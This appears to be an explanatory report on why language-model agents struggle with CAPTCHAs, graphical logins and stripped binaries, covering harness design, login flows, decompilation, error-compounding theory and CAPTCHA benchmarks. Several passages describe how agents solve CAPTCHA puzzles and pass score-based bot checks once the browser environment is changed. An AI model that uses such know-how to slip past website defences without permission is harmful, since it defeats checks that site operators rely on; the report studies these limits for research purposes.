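# Why language-model agents stall at CAPTCHAs, graphical logins and compiled binaries

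## The three barriers and how an agent meets them

A language-model agent is a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that repeatedly observes a computer, chooses an action and sees the result. Developers use agents to write software, fill in forms, collect information from websites and look for security flaws. Agents work well with text and command-line output, but much less reliably with three barriers that people and companies set up, often on purpose. CAPTCHAs are automated tests meant to admit people and stop programs. Login pages are designed for a person with a screen, a mouse and usually a phone. Compiled binaries are programs supplied as machine code, without their source code.

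Agents stall partly because of a modality gap, meaning they perform worse when the same kind of task comes as images, screen layouts or machine code instead of text. Other causes have little to do with the model. Some websites block browsers or accounts that look automated, and some developers instruct their agents to stop at certain pages.

### One turn of the loop

The model acts on the computer only through an ordinary program, called a harness, which runs the actions the model outputs and sends back the results. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* divides this cycle into five steps: send the model a task, inspect the actions it outputs, run them in order, capture the updated screen and send it back, and repeat until the model outputs no more actions.

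Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the corresponding guide for the Claude models, gives an example in which a user wants a picture of a cat saved to the desktop. Partway through the task, the model has a screenshot and requests a left click at (512, 742), measured in pixels from the top left corner, and a new screenshot. The harness clicks, captures the screen and sends the image back, which completes the turn. In another turn, the model requests three actions together: click at the top of the screen, type "pictures of cats" and take a screenshot. If the click fails, the harness has to skip the typing, because the text would land in the wrong place, and it returns an error message to the model. The loop ends when the model answers without requesting an action or the harness reaches its turn limit.

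*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), a benchmark that tests agents on old and new designs of the same websites, describes the computer as having a state *s* that the agent never receives. The agent receives an observation *o* = O(*s*), where the function O turns the state into HTML, an accessibility tree or a screenshot. At step *t* the model draws its response *y*ₜ from a probability distribution π(*y*ₜ | *h*ₜ), where the history *h*ₜ contains the observations up to that step and the model's earlier responses. Because full observations are large, agents often keep only the latest one and their own past responses.

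If two states produce the same observation and the history is the same, the model has no basis for acting differently in them. This is true even if a password window is open in only one of them, because O can leave the window out of the observation.

### One page, four observations

An agent that has only a terminal can download a login page and print the HTML that the server sent. If the page builds its form with JavaScript, which runs in the browser after the page loads, that HTML may not contain the form. The agent can get around this by controlling a browser from the command line. With the tool described in Playwright's *Snapshots*, each command prints the page's address, its title and a link to a file describing its contents. An agent can therefore read a web page through a terminal, provided that a program describes the page in text.

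The DOM is the tree of elements from which a browser builds the page. For this form it could be as short as:

```html
<form aria-label="Log In">
  <label>Email <input type="email"></label>
  <label>Password <input type="password"></label>
  <button>Submit</button>
</form>
```

Real pages are rarely so tidy. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) shows a single field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that takes over 100 lines of HTML, most of them wrappers, styling hooks and decoration. Vardanyan founded a company that makes a browser agent.

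Browsers and operating systems also provide an accessibility tree, a simplified text description of the interface that exists for screen readers. Vitest's *aria snapshots*, the documentation of a software-testing tool, prints a login form in this style:

```text
- form "Log In":
  - textbox "Email"
  - textbox "Password"
  - button "Submit"
```

Vardanyan's weight field shrinks to two entries. *Region4Web* (2026) describes the typical way an agent obtains the tree. Software requests it from Chrome through the browser's debugging interface, drops the nodes without content, and writes each remaining node as a line with an identifier, role, name and value. The model can also use identifiers to act on the page. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, every element has a reference such as "ref_3", which the model can click without knowing where the element is on the screen.

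But the tree is only as good as the labels the page's author supplied. Vardanyan found unlabelled buttons controlling date pickers even in well-known form builders, and *Region4Web* has to substitute the web address when an image or link has no name.

A screenshot of the same page is a grid of coloured pixels. The model has to recognise the boxes, read the labels and produce coordinates for a click. Matching a description such as "the blue button" to the right place on the screen is called grounding. Screenshots are available for every program with a display, which is why *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers desktop, mobile and web tasks, uses only screenshots in its main results. But a screenshot often takes more tokens, the word fragments used to measure a model's input, than a text reading of a typical page. Anthropic puts one screenshot at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens.

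These channels cover different parts of a page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of how to identify web agents, gives the example of a button below the visible area. An agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before it can select the button, while an agent reading the DOM or the accessibility tree may not need to. Screenshots work better for Google Sheets or Figma, which draw most of their interface on a canvas, a single element with no separate buttons inside it. According to Anthropic, the tree also often holds nothing usable for remote-desktop windows and for frames loaded from other websites, which is where CAPTCHA widgets usually sit.

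Design style also affects how easily an agent can read a page from its HTML or a screenshot. When Ishmam and Marino rebuilt three sites in six styles, the early-web versions had simple HTML but an awkward visual layout, with search boxes at the foot of the page. The modern versions had icons for controls, pop-up advertisements and more complicated HTML. Many agents therefore combine a text description with screenshots.

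### CAPTCHAs, from warped letters to silent scores

The search engine AltaVista deployed the first known CAPTCHA in 1997 to protect its form for submitting web addresses, and spam fell by 95%, according to United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI*. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University formalised the idea in 2000 and coined the acronym, which stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart".

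Early CAPTCHAs displayed a string of warped letters. The DOM contained the image and the answer box but not the letters as text, so that a program couldn't simply copy them. Optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of writing into text, gradually became able to read the letters. Designers then distorted them more, and people began to fail as well. United Nations University cites a usability study in which 8.66% of first attempts failed, and nearly 30% when answers were case-sensitive.

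Google bought the CAPTCHA service reCAPTCHA in 2009 and later moved to image grids, in which the visitor selects every tile that contains, for example, a bus. The visitor has to recognise objects rather than just read text, decide whether a sliver of a traffic-light pole counts, and click the corresponding tiles. Some grids replace a tile after each click, so the right answer changes as the visitor works.

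Slider puzzles add movement by having the visitor drag a piece along a track until it fills a gap in a picture. The check may cover the path of the drag as well as its end point. A person watches the piece and corrects its position continuously. Vardanyan points out that agents act through separate commands based on occasional, static views of the page, which works much better for clicking a button than for guiding a moving object.

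All of these checks are challenge-based, meaning that they set a visible puzzle. Score-based checks instead rate the visitor's browser, account and behaviour in the background. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds on their own websites. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, the most common of the services they found in a crawl of popular sites, assigns each session a score between 0.0 and 1.0. The website compares the score with a threshold, 0.5 by default, and can then admit the visitor or require further proof. Turnstile, from the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare, inspects the browser environment, with or without a checkbox on the page. Better image recognition doesn't help an agent pass either check, because neither sets a visual puzzle.

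The older reCAPTCHA v2 mixes the two designs. One version has an "I'm not a robot" checkbox and another has no visible widget, but both show an image grid only when the background signals are inconclusive. An agent's browser can therefore affect whether it gets a puzzle at all. Google has since moved v2 and v3 into Google Cloud Fraud Defense, and Ousat and colleagues report that the verification process they studied continues under the new name.

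### Following one login

A login flow is the whole sequence that proves identity, including forms, redirects, pop-ups and second factors. Suppose an employee's agent has to open an expense system, and the company uses a separate identity provider, a service that handles logins for many applications.

The login flow starts with a form, which is the step most like ordinary web work. The form's fields and button appear in the DOM, normally with labels, and an agent that has the password can fill in and submit the form by element reference or by mouse.

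The server then sends a redirect, an instruction to load a different address, which the browser follows without displaying anything. The identity provider's page has a new DOM, so the agent's element references from the old page no longer work. Anthropic tells developers to return an error in that case so that the model reads the page again. Some services open the provider in a separate window instead. An agent that watches only the original tab then sees no change unless its harness reports the new window.

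After the password, the provider requires a second factor. The box for a six-digit code is in the DOM, but the code is in a text message or an authenticator app on the employee's phone. If the provider sends a push notification instead, the page may display a number that the employee has to confirm on the phone, and the agent can only wait. Some harnesses can supply the code. Nous Research's *Browser Automation* describes a tool that fills in saved logins and second-factor codes.

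The provider might offer a passkey in place of the password and code. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys, a public one stored by the website and a private one kept by the user's device. To log in, the website sends a random value, and the device asks for a fingerprint, a face or a PIN before signing the value with the private key. The button that starts this process is in the DOM, but the browser or operating system shows the prompt outside the page, so neither the DOM nor a screenshot of the page includes it. A screenshot of the whole desktop may show the prompt, but the agent still can't provide a fingerprint. If the passkey is on a phone, the employee typically scans a QR code and approves the login there.

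| Step | In the DOM | Only on the screen | On another device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password form | Fields, labels, button | Nothing essential | Nothing |
| Redirect | The new page, after it loads | Browser warnings, window frame | Nothing |
| Second factor | Box for the code, or a number to match | Nothing essential | The code or the approval |
| Passkey | Button that starts the process | Browser or system prompt | The approval, if a phone holds the passkey |

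Smaller interruptions can also stop an agent. A JavaScript dialog, the plain box with an "OK" button that some sites use for warnings, blocks the page underneath it. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome*, which covers a browser extension for the company's coding agent, tells the user to dismiss the dialog by hand. Nous Research gives its agent a separate tool for these dialogs.

### What a compiler leaves behind

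An agent can print the contents of a compiled binary as characters in any terminal, but working out what those characters mean is difficult.

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into machine code, the bytes that a processor executes. This small C function, made up for illustration, checks whether an account has had more than three failed login attempts:

```c
int is_locked(int attempts) {
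    return attempts > 3;
}
```

A compiler for 64-bit Intel processors can turn it into nine bytes, written here in hexadecimal:

```text
31 C0 83 FF 03 0F 9F C0 C3
```

They encode four instructions: set the result to zero, compare the input with 3, set the result to one if the input was greater, and return. A decompiler is a tool that reconstructs approximate source code from machine code. Ghidra, a free one from the US National Security Agency, would produce something close to this:

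```c
bool FUN_00101140(int param_1)
{
  return 3 < param_1;
}
```

The decompiled code preserves the arithmetic but not the names, because this example assumes a stripped binary. Stripping deletes the symbol table, which pairs function and variable names with memory addresses, and any debugging information, which can include the names of parameters and local variables. The instructions stay the same, so the program runs as before. The decompiler labels the function by its address, and nothing in its output connects the number 3 with locking an account. This is manageable in a function this small, but in a program of many thousands of lines, the reader must infer the purpose of each nameless function from what it computes and which other functions call it.

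Stripping usually leaves the text that a program uses while running, such as error messages. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how such text helped an agent during the development of a test of reverse engineering, the work of recovering what a binary does. One early test program still contained the internal name of a hidden feature as readable text. The agent searched the file for text, found the name and located the feature's trigger without analysing any code. The researchers then removed the text and added a check for similar leaks.

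Software makers can go further than stripping. Obfuscation rewrites code to make its purpose hard to follow. Packing compresses or encrypts the code until the program starts, so a decompiler at first recovers little beyond the unpacking routine. Analysts commonly have only the binary for firmware, commercial software and malicious programs. Spence and colleagues cite a US government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, 46.5% of which come from vendors that do not release source code.

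### Three ways to convert what the agent cannot read

The OCR pathway turns text in an image into text that a language model can read. An OCR program finds the characters in a screenshot and returns the words, usually with their positions, and the harness adds them to the model's input. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes many agents built this way. One of them, AssistGUI, combined Google's OCR with an object detector to parse the screens of productivity programs such as Photoshop. OCR is useful for text that has no accessible description, but it can't identify which tile in a CAPTCHA contains a bus.

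The graphical user interface (GUI) pathway lets the agent see screenshots and use a mouse and keyboard. Its success depends on grounding, the model's ability to locate targets on the screen, and some errors come from simple geometry. Harnesses often shrink a screenshot to fit the model's limits and then have to scale the model's coordinates back up. In sample code from Anthropic, a screen of 1512 by 982 pixels shrinks by a factor of about 0.88, which reduces a calendar cell 24 pixels wide to about 21. The model gives the screen position *x* as 0.88*x*, so a harness that doesn't divide by 0.88 will consistently miss in the same direction. A zoom command lets the model inspect small areas at full resolution.

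Some harnesses draw numbered boxes around the clickable elements so the model can pick one by number instead of estimating its position. Vardanyan reports that this works with a handful of elements, but that on a dense calendar the labels overlap and become unreadable.

The decompiler turns machine code into a form of text that language models handle well, roughly as OCR does for images. Unlike OCR, it also has to guess at structure, types and variables that the compiler discarded. All three conversions lose some information.

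### Ability, trust and permission

An agent may stop at a login page or a CAPTCHA for any of three quite different reasons, and a log that records only "task failed" doesn't show which.

In a failure of ability, the agent is free to continue but cannot do the step. In October 2025 Vardanyan tested Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, on date pickers with cells 24 pixels wide. The agent frequently missed the right day and sometimes spent several minutes on one date, although no website had rejected it and no rule required it to stop. This is one developer's observation of a product whose internals OpenAI had not disclosed, and such products can change a lot in a year, so it is more useful as an example of the category than as a measure of current agents.

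The website decides whether to trust an agent. Ousat and colleagues ran browser agents against score-based checks under several browser configurations and found that acceptance depended on the state of the browser and account. Rejected agents passed after a change of browser environment, without any retraining of the model, which makes the finding fairly convincing. However, the experiment used the researchers' own test sites, and other operators may set stricter thresholds.

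When an agent stops for lack of permission, it is following the developer's rules. Anthropic says that when Claude Code meets a login page or a CAPTCHA in Chrome, it pauses and asks the user to deal with it, which is called a human handover. The pause doesn't show whether the model could have handled the page itself. Anthropic's guide to desktop control explains how a developer can supply a username and password so that Claude logs in, which suggests that the rule belongs to the product rather than the model. Under OpenAI's guide, a user can approve a login in advance, but the agent should ask for fresh confirmation immediately before solving a CAPTCHA.

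The categories can overlap within a single attempt. If reCAPTCHA v2 flags the browser as suspicious, it can show the agent an image grid. If the agent then misreads a tile, a researcher who counts only solved and unsolved grids will record a failure of ability, even though the same model might never have seen the grid in a browser that wasn't flagged. To separate the causes, a study has to vary either the browser or the model while keeping the other fixed, and record the developer's rules for the agent.

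## What theory predicts about where agents fail

There are three theoretical reasons to expect agents to stall at these barriers. Converting a screen or a program into text loses information, small errors compound over a long task, and CAPTCHA designers chose problems they believed programs couldn't solve. The first two reasons are largely mathematical, so the open question is whether their assumptions fit real agents. The third is shakier because it depends on what researchers in 2003 believed was difficult for programs.

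### Losing information in conversion

An OCR program may return the same text, "Drag the piece into the gap", for two slider puzzles whose gaps are in different places. A model that receives only that text cannot determine where to drag the piece.

There is an exact limit on how well such a model can do. Let *z* be the text that the converter produces and *y* a possible answer. Then:

```text
best accuracy = sum over z of  P(z) × max over y of P(y | z)
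```

The best a model can do with each text is give the answer that is most often correct when that text appears. If the gap is equally likely to be in any of 20 positions given the text, no model can expect to be right more than 5% of the time. This limit applies only to information that has been lost, not to information that survives in a form that is hard to use, as is common with machine code.

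An agent can copy an invoice number from a screenshot's OCR output because the answer consists of characters. The output lacks the information needed to solve a slider puzzle, since even OCR programs that return word positions drop shape and movement. Models that take screenshots directly avoid this loss, but Song, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *HLL* that several of them transcribed text CAPTCHAs almost perfectly and did far worse on some spatial and ordered puzzles, so information loss can't be the whole explanation for those models' failures.

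DOM text has a similar gap wherever a page draws on a canvas. According to an O'Reilly programming guide, a canvas has no inherent DOM where a screen reader could look up its text and images. An agent reading the DOM can therefore use an ordinary search box above a canvas chart, but it can't read the height of a bar in the chart. The web-standards body W3C tells page authors to supply equivalent content inside the canvas element, so how much an agent loses depends on whether the author did so.

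Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*, argue that agents should work from screenshots alone because text representations are noisy and incomplete. They cite a survey of a million home pages in which 95.9% had accessibility errors, such as missing labels, with an average of 56.8 errors per page. The survey counted errors of every severity, so it doesn't mean that agents would fail on 95.9% of pages. Gou and colleagues also call screenshots "information-complete", which is an overstatement because a screenshot omits the address behind a link and the contents of a closed menu. An agent can recover much of this by clicking.

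Compilation discards names, comments and some type information. The function `is_locked` from the previous section returns true when `attempts > 3`. A shop's function `needs_approval`, which returns true when `items > 3`, could compile to the same nine bytes, and nobody could tell the two apart from those bytes alone. Some type information survives, since the compiler used an instruction for signed numbers and would have used a different one for an unsigned input. But if the programmer had defined `LoginCount` as another name for `int`, that name would not show in the instructions.

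The compiler has to preserve behaviour, so an agent can still work out what the function returns for an input of 4, or find an input that makes it return true. It can't recover the programmer's intention in the same way. If a comment in the source said that accounts lock after five failed attempts, but the code compared the count with 3, a reader would spot the bug immediately. The binary keeps only the comparison, and nothing about it looks wrong. The loss of comments and other clues to intention matters most when the agent has only a fragment of the program, without the error messages and calling functions that would give it context.

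A researcher can test this argument by giving the same model the same task with the lost information restored. If adding the original names, the positions or a description of the canvas makes no difference, the loss didn't cause the failure. A success rate above the theoretical limit would mean that the text still contained the answer, as when Spence and colleagues left the name of a hidden feature in their test program.

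### Small errors over many actions

Suppose a task takes *n* actions, each succeeds with probability *p*, and no outcome affects another. The agent completes the task only if every action succeeds, so the probabilities multiply to give a *pⁿ* chance of completion.

| Success per action | 10 actions | 30 actions | 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 74% | 37% |
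| 0.999 | 99% | 97% | 90% |

If the actions differ in difficulty, the probability of completing the task is the product of the actions' success probabilities, and one hard step can matter more than all the others. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on each of nine actions and half the time on the tenth completes 46% of its tasks.

The formula treats every error as fatal, but an agent receives a new observation after each turn and can often correct a mistake. If it notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors, the success rate per action rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. With *p* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.8, the rate becomes 0.99, and success over ten actions rises from 60% to 90%. A benchmark that stops at the first error could therefore make an agent look much worse than it is in use. Gou and colleagues do warn that one grounding error can get an agent stuck and fail the whole task, which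 is plausible for a click that submits a form too early.

If errors compound, success rates should fall as tasks get longer, even when each action is equally difficult. If success rates stay flat, the agent either makes hardly any errors or repairs nearly all of them, and compounding can't explain why it stalls.

### How far retrying helps

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. This is the expected pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts. The agent that completes 60% of its ten-action tasks would solve 94% of them with three attempts at each.

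Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, apply this formula to CAPTCHAs. They also calculate the average number of attempts a model makes if it stops at its first success, (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) / *p*. A model that solves 40% of puzzles at the first attempt would succeed within three attempts 78% of the time, and would make about two attempts on average. Wang and colleagues mostly calculated these rates from single attempts instead of running full sequences. They assume that attempts are independent when the model, prompt and puzzle type stay the same and each attempt brings a new puzzle. They report checking the approximation on some of the tasks.

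A time limit reduces the benefit by capping the agent's turns rather than its attempts. Suppose a puzzle expires after two minutes and each turn of the agent's loop takes ten seconds. The agent has 12 turns, so a puzzle that needs ten actions leaves room for only two corrections. If time runs out, the agent loses its progress and has to start a new puzzle. A deadline can also apply after the puzzle. According to Google's *Verifying the user's response*, passing reCAPTCHA produces a token that lasts two minutes and can be verified only once. An agent that passes the check and then spends three minutes on the rest of the form has to run the check again.

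Logins usually limit the number of failures. The digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, set a general limit of 100 consecutive failed attempts with one authenticator, such as a password or a code generator, on one account. Services may choose a lower limit. For a PIN that unlocks a key on the user's device, the limit is 10. NIST based the figure of 100 partly on the chance of guessing a six-digit code. By the retry formula, that chance over 100 attempts is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10,000.

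After the last permitted failure, the service disables the authenticator, and the user has to register it again. This makes retrying risky for an honest agent too. With a 60% chance of success per attempt and a limit of three, about 6% of logins would end in a lockout, leaving the employee worse off than if the agent had never tried.

Real attempts are often not independent. An agent with the wrong password will fail however often it tries. If it has the wrong password for half its logins and the other half always work, it succeeds on 50% of first attempts. The formula then predicts 88% success within three attempts, but the true figure is still 50%. A website may also tighten its checks after each failure, which lowers the chance of success on the next attempt.

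The same kind of correlation raises the completion rate on long tasks above *pⁿ*. Suppose an agent gets every action right on half of all websites and 90% of actions right on the rest. Its average is 95% per action, but it completes 67% of ten-action tasks rather than 60%, because its errors cluster on the difficult sites. But one wrong click can also make the next action harder, which pushes the completion rate below *pⁿ*. Researchers can detect repeated errors by comparing pass@k measured from actual attempts with the calculated value. A measured curve that levels off early is a sign that the agent keeps failing for the same reason.

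### Does breaking a CAPTCHA solve an AI problem?

*CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum, Hopper and Langford, gave CAPTCHAs a theoretical basis. Nobody can prove that a program will never pass a test that people pass, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is itself such a program. Cryptographers similarly can't prove that factoring large numbers is hard, so they assume it and then show that breaking a code would require factoring. *CAPTCHA* uses the same approach, but assumes that an unsolved problem in artificial intelligence is hard and shows that passing the test would require solving it.

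They define an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA as a test that at least a fraction α of people pass with a probability greater than β. Any program that passes with a probability greater than η must provide a way to solve a hard AI problem. An AI problem here means a set of questions, a probability distribution over them and a correct answer to each. It is hard if no current program solves it to a stated accuracy within a stated time and AI researchers agree that finding such a program would be difficult.

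In the simplest design, the test shows a distorted picture of a word, and the test-taker must identify the word. A program that passes can, by definition, read words under those distortions. Another design, MATCHA, shows two images, and the test-taker must decide whether one is a distorted copy of the other. Someone with a program that passes MATCHA could identify a distorted picture by using the program to compare it with every image in the test's collection. The paper proves that this method finds the right image with probability at least η / (1 + 2*N*(1 − η)), where η is the program's success rate on the test and *N* is the number of images. This guarantee is weak, because for a program that passes 99% of the time on a collection of 1,000 images, the guaranteed probability is under 5%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

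Von Ahn and colleagues call the outcome "win-win" because either the CAPTCHA holds and websites can keep programs out, or someone breaks it and AI research advances. A website can also widen a small gap between people and programs by setting several puzzles. If a program passes one puzzle 10% of the time, it passes two in a row 1% of the time. To allow for human mistakes, the site can require at least four correct answers out of five. Someone who solves 90% of single puzzles would then pass 92% of the time, and a program that solves 40% would pass 9% of the time. But repetition only works while people do better than programs, and few people want to solve five puzzles to log in.

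An attack may solve very little, which weakens the argument. Von Ahn and colleagues themselves describe a program by Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik that passed Yahoo's distorted-word test about 80% of the time. They welcome it as progress in text recognition but acknowledge there is no proof that it could read words under other distortions. The 2021 survey *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* reports that some attacks avoid the underlying AI problem by exploiting a weakness in one scheme's design.

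Those schemes don't refute the 2003 argument, because they never met the definition. Either they had no valid proof connecting them to an AI problem, or the problem wasn't as hard as people thought. But this makes the argument much less useful, since a website's owner may learn that a scheme falls short only when someone breaks it. The win-win argument also leaves out a third outcome, in which a person solves the CAPTCHA for a program. The test works as intended, but the program gets in without anyone having solved an AI problem. Wang and colleagues cite measurements of services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, at roughly 0.5 to 2 US cents each.

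General-purpose models fit the argument better than the earlier attacks do. Their developers didn't build them for one puzzle type, so a model that picks out the buses in an image grid is good evidence that programs can recognise buses. But the order of events differs from the one hoped for in the paper. The ability came from other research, and solving CAPTCHAs was a side effect. Browserbase argues that developers will eventually automate any task that has a correct answer, according to @IT's *AIエージェント時代、CAPTCHAは消えるのか* (2026). The company promotes a system for verifying agents' identities, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but von Ahn and colleagues had already noted that many AI researchers expected all such problems to be solved eventually.

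The argument doesn't apply to score-based checks. In *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3*, Google's announcement of the service, Liu (2018) wrote that puzzles had already moved to a "secondary role" in v2, where about half of users passed with a single click. Version 3 has no puzzle, so it contains no AI problem for a program to solve. It also doesn't meet the paper's requirement that a CAPTCHA's security must not depend on secret code or data, because Google doesn't publish the model that produces the scores. An agent passes when its visit resembles those the service trusts, which doesn't demonstrate any skill. The section on live websites examines the signals used to judge that resemblance.

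A low score can also lead to a different barrier. Google's developer guide *reCAPTCHA v3* recommends that websites require a second factor or email verification when a login gets a low score.

### Predictions for the three barriers

The theory predicts that success on puzzle CAPTCHAs will differ greatly by type. Models should do well where the answer is a word or an object, and worse where they have to place a piece precisely or carry out many actions in order. Roughly equal success on all types would count against the theory. Retries should help when each one brings a new puzzle of a type the model sometimes solves. On score-based checks, changing the browser should affect the score, but changing the model should not if the browser and its behaviour stay the same. If a model with better vision gets better scores with the same browser and behaviour, the distinction between ability and trust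 is wrong, or at least too sharp.

For logins, theory predicts that an agent will handle labelled forms well, succeed less often with each extra redirect or pop-up, and almost always fail at a step that needs something it doesn't have. NIST describes authentication processes that demonstrate intent by requiring the user to respond explicitly to each request, for example by pressing a button on a security key. This is meant to make it harder for malware to use the key without the owner's knowledge, but it also stops an agent working alone. Retrying won't help at that step, but handing it to a person should. If agents still fail just as often after a person has completed the step, the cause lies elsewhere in the login flow.

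Agents should fail differently on compiled binaries, because they can usually work on a copy of the file with no time limit or lockout. An agent can run the program, check its answer and try again, so extra attempts should help more than they do at a login. Agents should do better on questions about what the code does than on questions about what its author meant, and missing names should matter more in larger programs. If restoring the names doesn't improve results even on large programs, the difficulty must come from following the logic, and an agent would probably struggle with the source code as well. A later section covers the measured effect of stripping symbols.

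## Laboratory tests of CAPTCHA solving

Six benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 tested language models on CAPTCHA puzzles, either on the researchers' own web pages or as saved images. No live service judged the browser or the account, so a failure in these tests suggests a problem with the model or its harness. As predicted, success depended heavily on the type of puzzle. By spring 2026, several models transcribed warped text perfectly, but the best model still failed nearly half the puzzles that require selecting icons in a given order.

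Scores from different CAPTCHA benchmarks are hard to compare because the benchmarks differ in their puzzles, in how they connect the model to the page and in what they count as a correct click.

### What the models of 2025 could solve

For *Open CaptchaWorld*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) built 225 puzzles of 20 types, such as adding up dice, holding down a button, or rotating an object to match a picture. They left out warped text and plain image classification because simple programs could already handle both. They tested nine language models in a browser using Browser Use, an open-source harness. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, while the best agent, which ran OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 25.0%. The older o1 solved 5.0%, although its run cost the most, at $94.60.

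Each agent attempted each of the 20 types once, so a single puzzle moved its score by about five percentage points. For 8 successes out of 20, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 22% to 61%. Even the top of that range is far below the human score, but the order of the agents behind o3 doesn't mean much.

The evidence that some puzzle types are harder than others is stronger. All nine models could find a given animal, but at least nine of the 20 types, including dice counting and the slide puzzle, were too hard for all of them. If all types had been equally hard, about three would have gone unsolved by chance.

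*MCA-Bench*, by Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), first circulated in June 2025 and also describes models of that time. It has 4,000 test puzzles in 20 tasks. Besides testing general models, the researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which means that they trained it further on examples, in this case more than 180,000 puzzles of the same kinds. They then compared it with people at the first attempt:

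| Puzzle | People | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Typing distorted words | 84% | 98.5% |
| Picking objects in a 3×3 grid | 88% | 96% |
| Sliding a block into place | 74% | 36% |
| Rotating a block into place | 76% | 28% |
| Clicking numbers that add up to a total | 78% | 2.5% |
| Finding two misplaced tiles | 80.5% | 1.5% |

Averaged over all 20 tasks, people passed 85.5% of the time and the model 64.3%. But the model scored higher than people on seven tasks, and on those a website can't set a pass mark that admits most people and keeps the model out.

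The general models did surprisingly badly on an old-fashioned type of CAPTCHA, distorted random strings of letters and digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 14% of these within two attempts, compared with 92% of the distorted-word puzzles. This may be because a model can guess a half-legible word from the letters it can read, but can't do the same for a random string. That explanation hasn't been tested, and the two tasks may also differ in how badly they distort the characters.

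Later in 2025, Song, Chang and colleagues collected 1,839 puzzles from real websites for CAPTCHA-X, the benchmark in *Reasoning under Vision*. Its seven categories include reCAPTCHA and hCaptcha image grids and Gobang, a board puzzle. The model sees a saved image and has to give the coordinates of every click in the right order. Each click must land inside a region the researchers marked by hand.

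The paper reports an accuracy of about 15.7% for commercial models, but this is the average of all ten models in the results, including four open models, when they gave coordinates without writing out their reasoning. The six commercial models averaged about 22.7%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.9% and o3 at 5.8%. On Open CaptchaWorld, o3 had the highest score, 40.0%, which is a good reason not to treat any of these scores as a general measure of CAPTCHA ability.

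Wang and colleagues tested seven models, most of them newer, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 18 of the Open CaptchaWorld types. The models answered from images and didn't control a browser. They solved 42.3% on average at the first attempt, and GPT-5 solved 59.4%. On path-finding puzzles the average exceeded 60%, whereas only two of Luo's nine agents had solved one. The improvement probably comes partly from better models and partly from not having to operate the page, but the comparison can't separate the two.

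Six types stayed below 20%: counting dice, placing a dot, picking an area, clicking in order, matching a rotation and selecting patches. The rotation result is surprising because o3 had solved that type in Open CaptchaWorld. An agent in a browser can turn the object a little, look at the result and turn it again, while a model given a saved image can't do this. One agent's success is weak evidence, but it suggests that removing the browser doesn't always make a puzzle easier.

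### Reasoning, prompts and retries

In CAPTCHA-X, asking the six commercial models to write out their reasoning before giving coordinates raised their average score from 22.7% to 29.4%. Song, Chang and colleagues report a gain of 38.75% across their models, but this is relative to the starting score, and for most models the change was a few percentage points. On icon puzzles, o3's score fell from 29.8% to 22.0%. The comparison also doesn't measure performance without any reasoning, since models such as o3 reason internally before they answer.

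They also argue that reasoning helps most on the hardest puzzle types, but this is hard to judge because they measure relative gains. A model that goes from 1% to 2% has a relative gain of 100%, while one that goes from 50% to 60% has a gain of 20%, although the second solves far more additional puzzles. Hard types start from low scores, so they would tend to show large relative gains anyway.

Luo and colleagues asked people and models to count the steps needed to solve a puzzle that involves clicking icons in order. A person counted three, while o3 counted five because it listed memorising the order and checking the page after each click as separate steps. Luo and colleagues call this overthinking, but they had asked o3 to describe a solution, so the example doesn't show that extra steps cause it to fail when it acts.

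When Wang and colleagues rewrote the instructions for each puzzle type, the average success rate rose only from 42.3% to 43.4%. They also gave GPT-5 two solved examples of each of the six hard types. Its success rate rose from 10% to 25% on clicking in order and from 0% to 50% on rotation, but it solved no puzzles of the other four types. The original dataset has only about 15 puzzles per type, so the two increases may reflect just a few more solved puzzles. With the examples, GPT-5 took an average of 43 seconds per puzzle, two to three times as long as without them.

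Retries barely helped the fine-tuned model in MCA-Bench. It solved 28% of rotating blocks at the first attempt and 28.5% within five attempts. On sliding blocks it went from 36% to 36.5%. If its attempts had been independent, it would have solved 81% of rotating blocks and 89% of sliding blocks within five. People went from 76% to 96.5% on rotating blocks with one extra attempt.

This early levelling-off indicates repeated errors. The model did not change its approach after failing, whereas people corrected their mistakes. The result doesn't refute the calculation by Wang and colleagues, because they assume a new puzzle on every attempt, while pass@k normally counts repeated attempts at the same one. How much an agent gains from retrying therefore depends on whether the website replaces the puzzle after a mistake.

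### Giving common puzzles more weight

Most benchmarks give rare and common puzzle types equal weight. To try to correct for this in *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sent an agent to the login and registration pages of 10,000 websites and found CAPTCHAs on 2,095 of them. They sorted these into 18 types, assembled 1,000 puzzles, and weighted each type by the estimated traffic of the sites that use it. Two types of image grid account for 71% of the weight. One has nine separate pictures, and the other has 16 squares that the visitor has to check for an object such as a traffic light.

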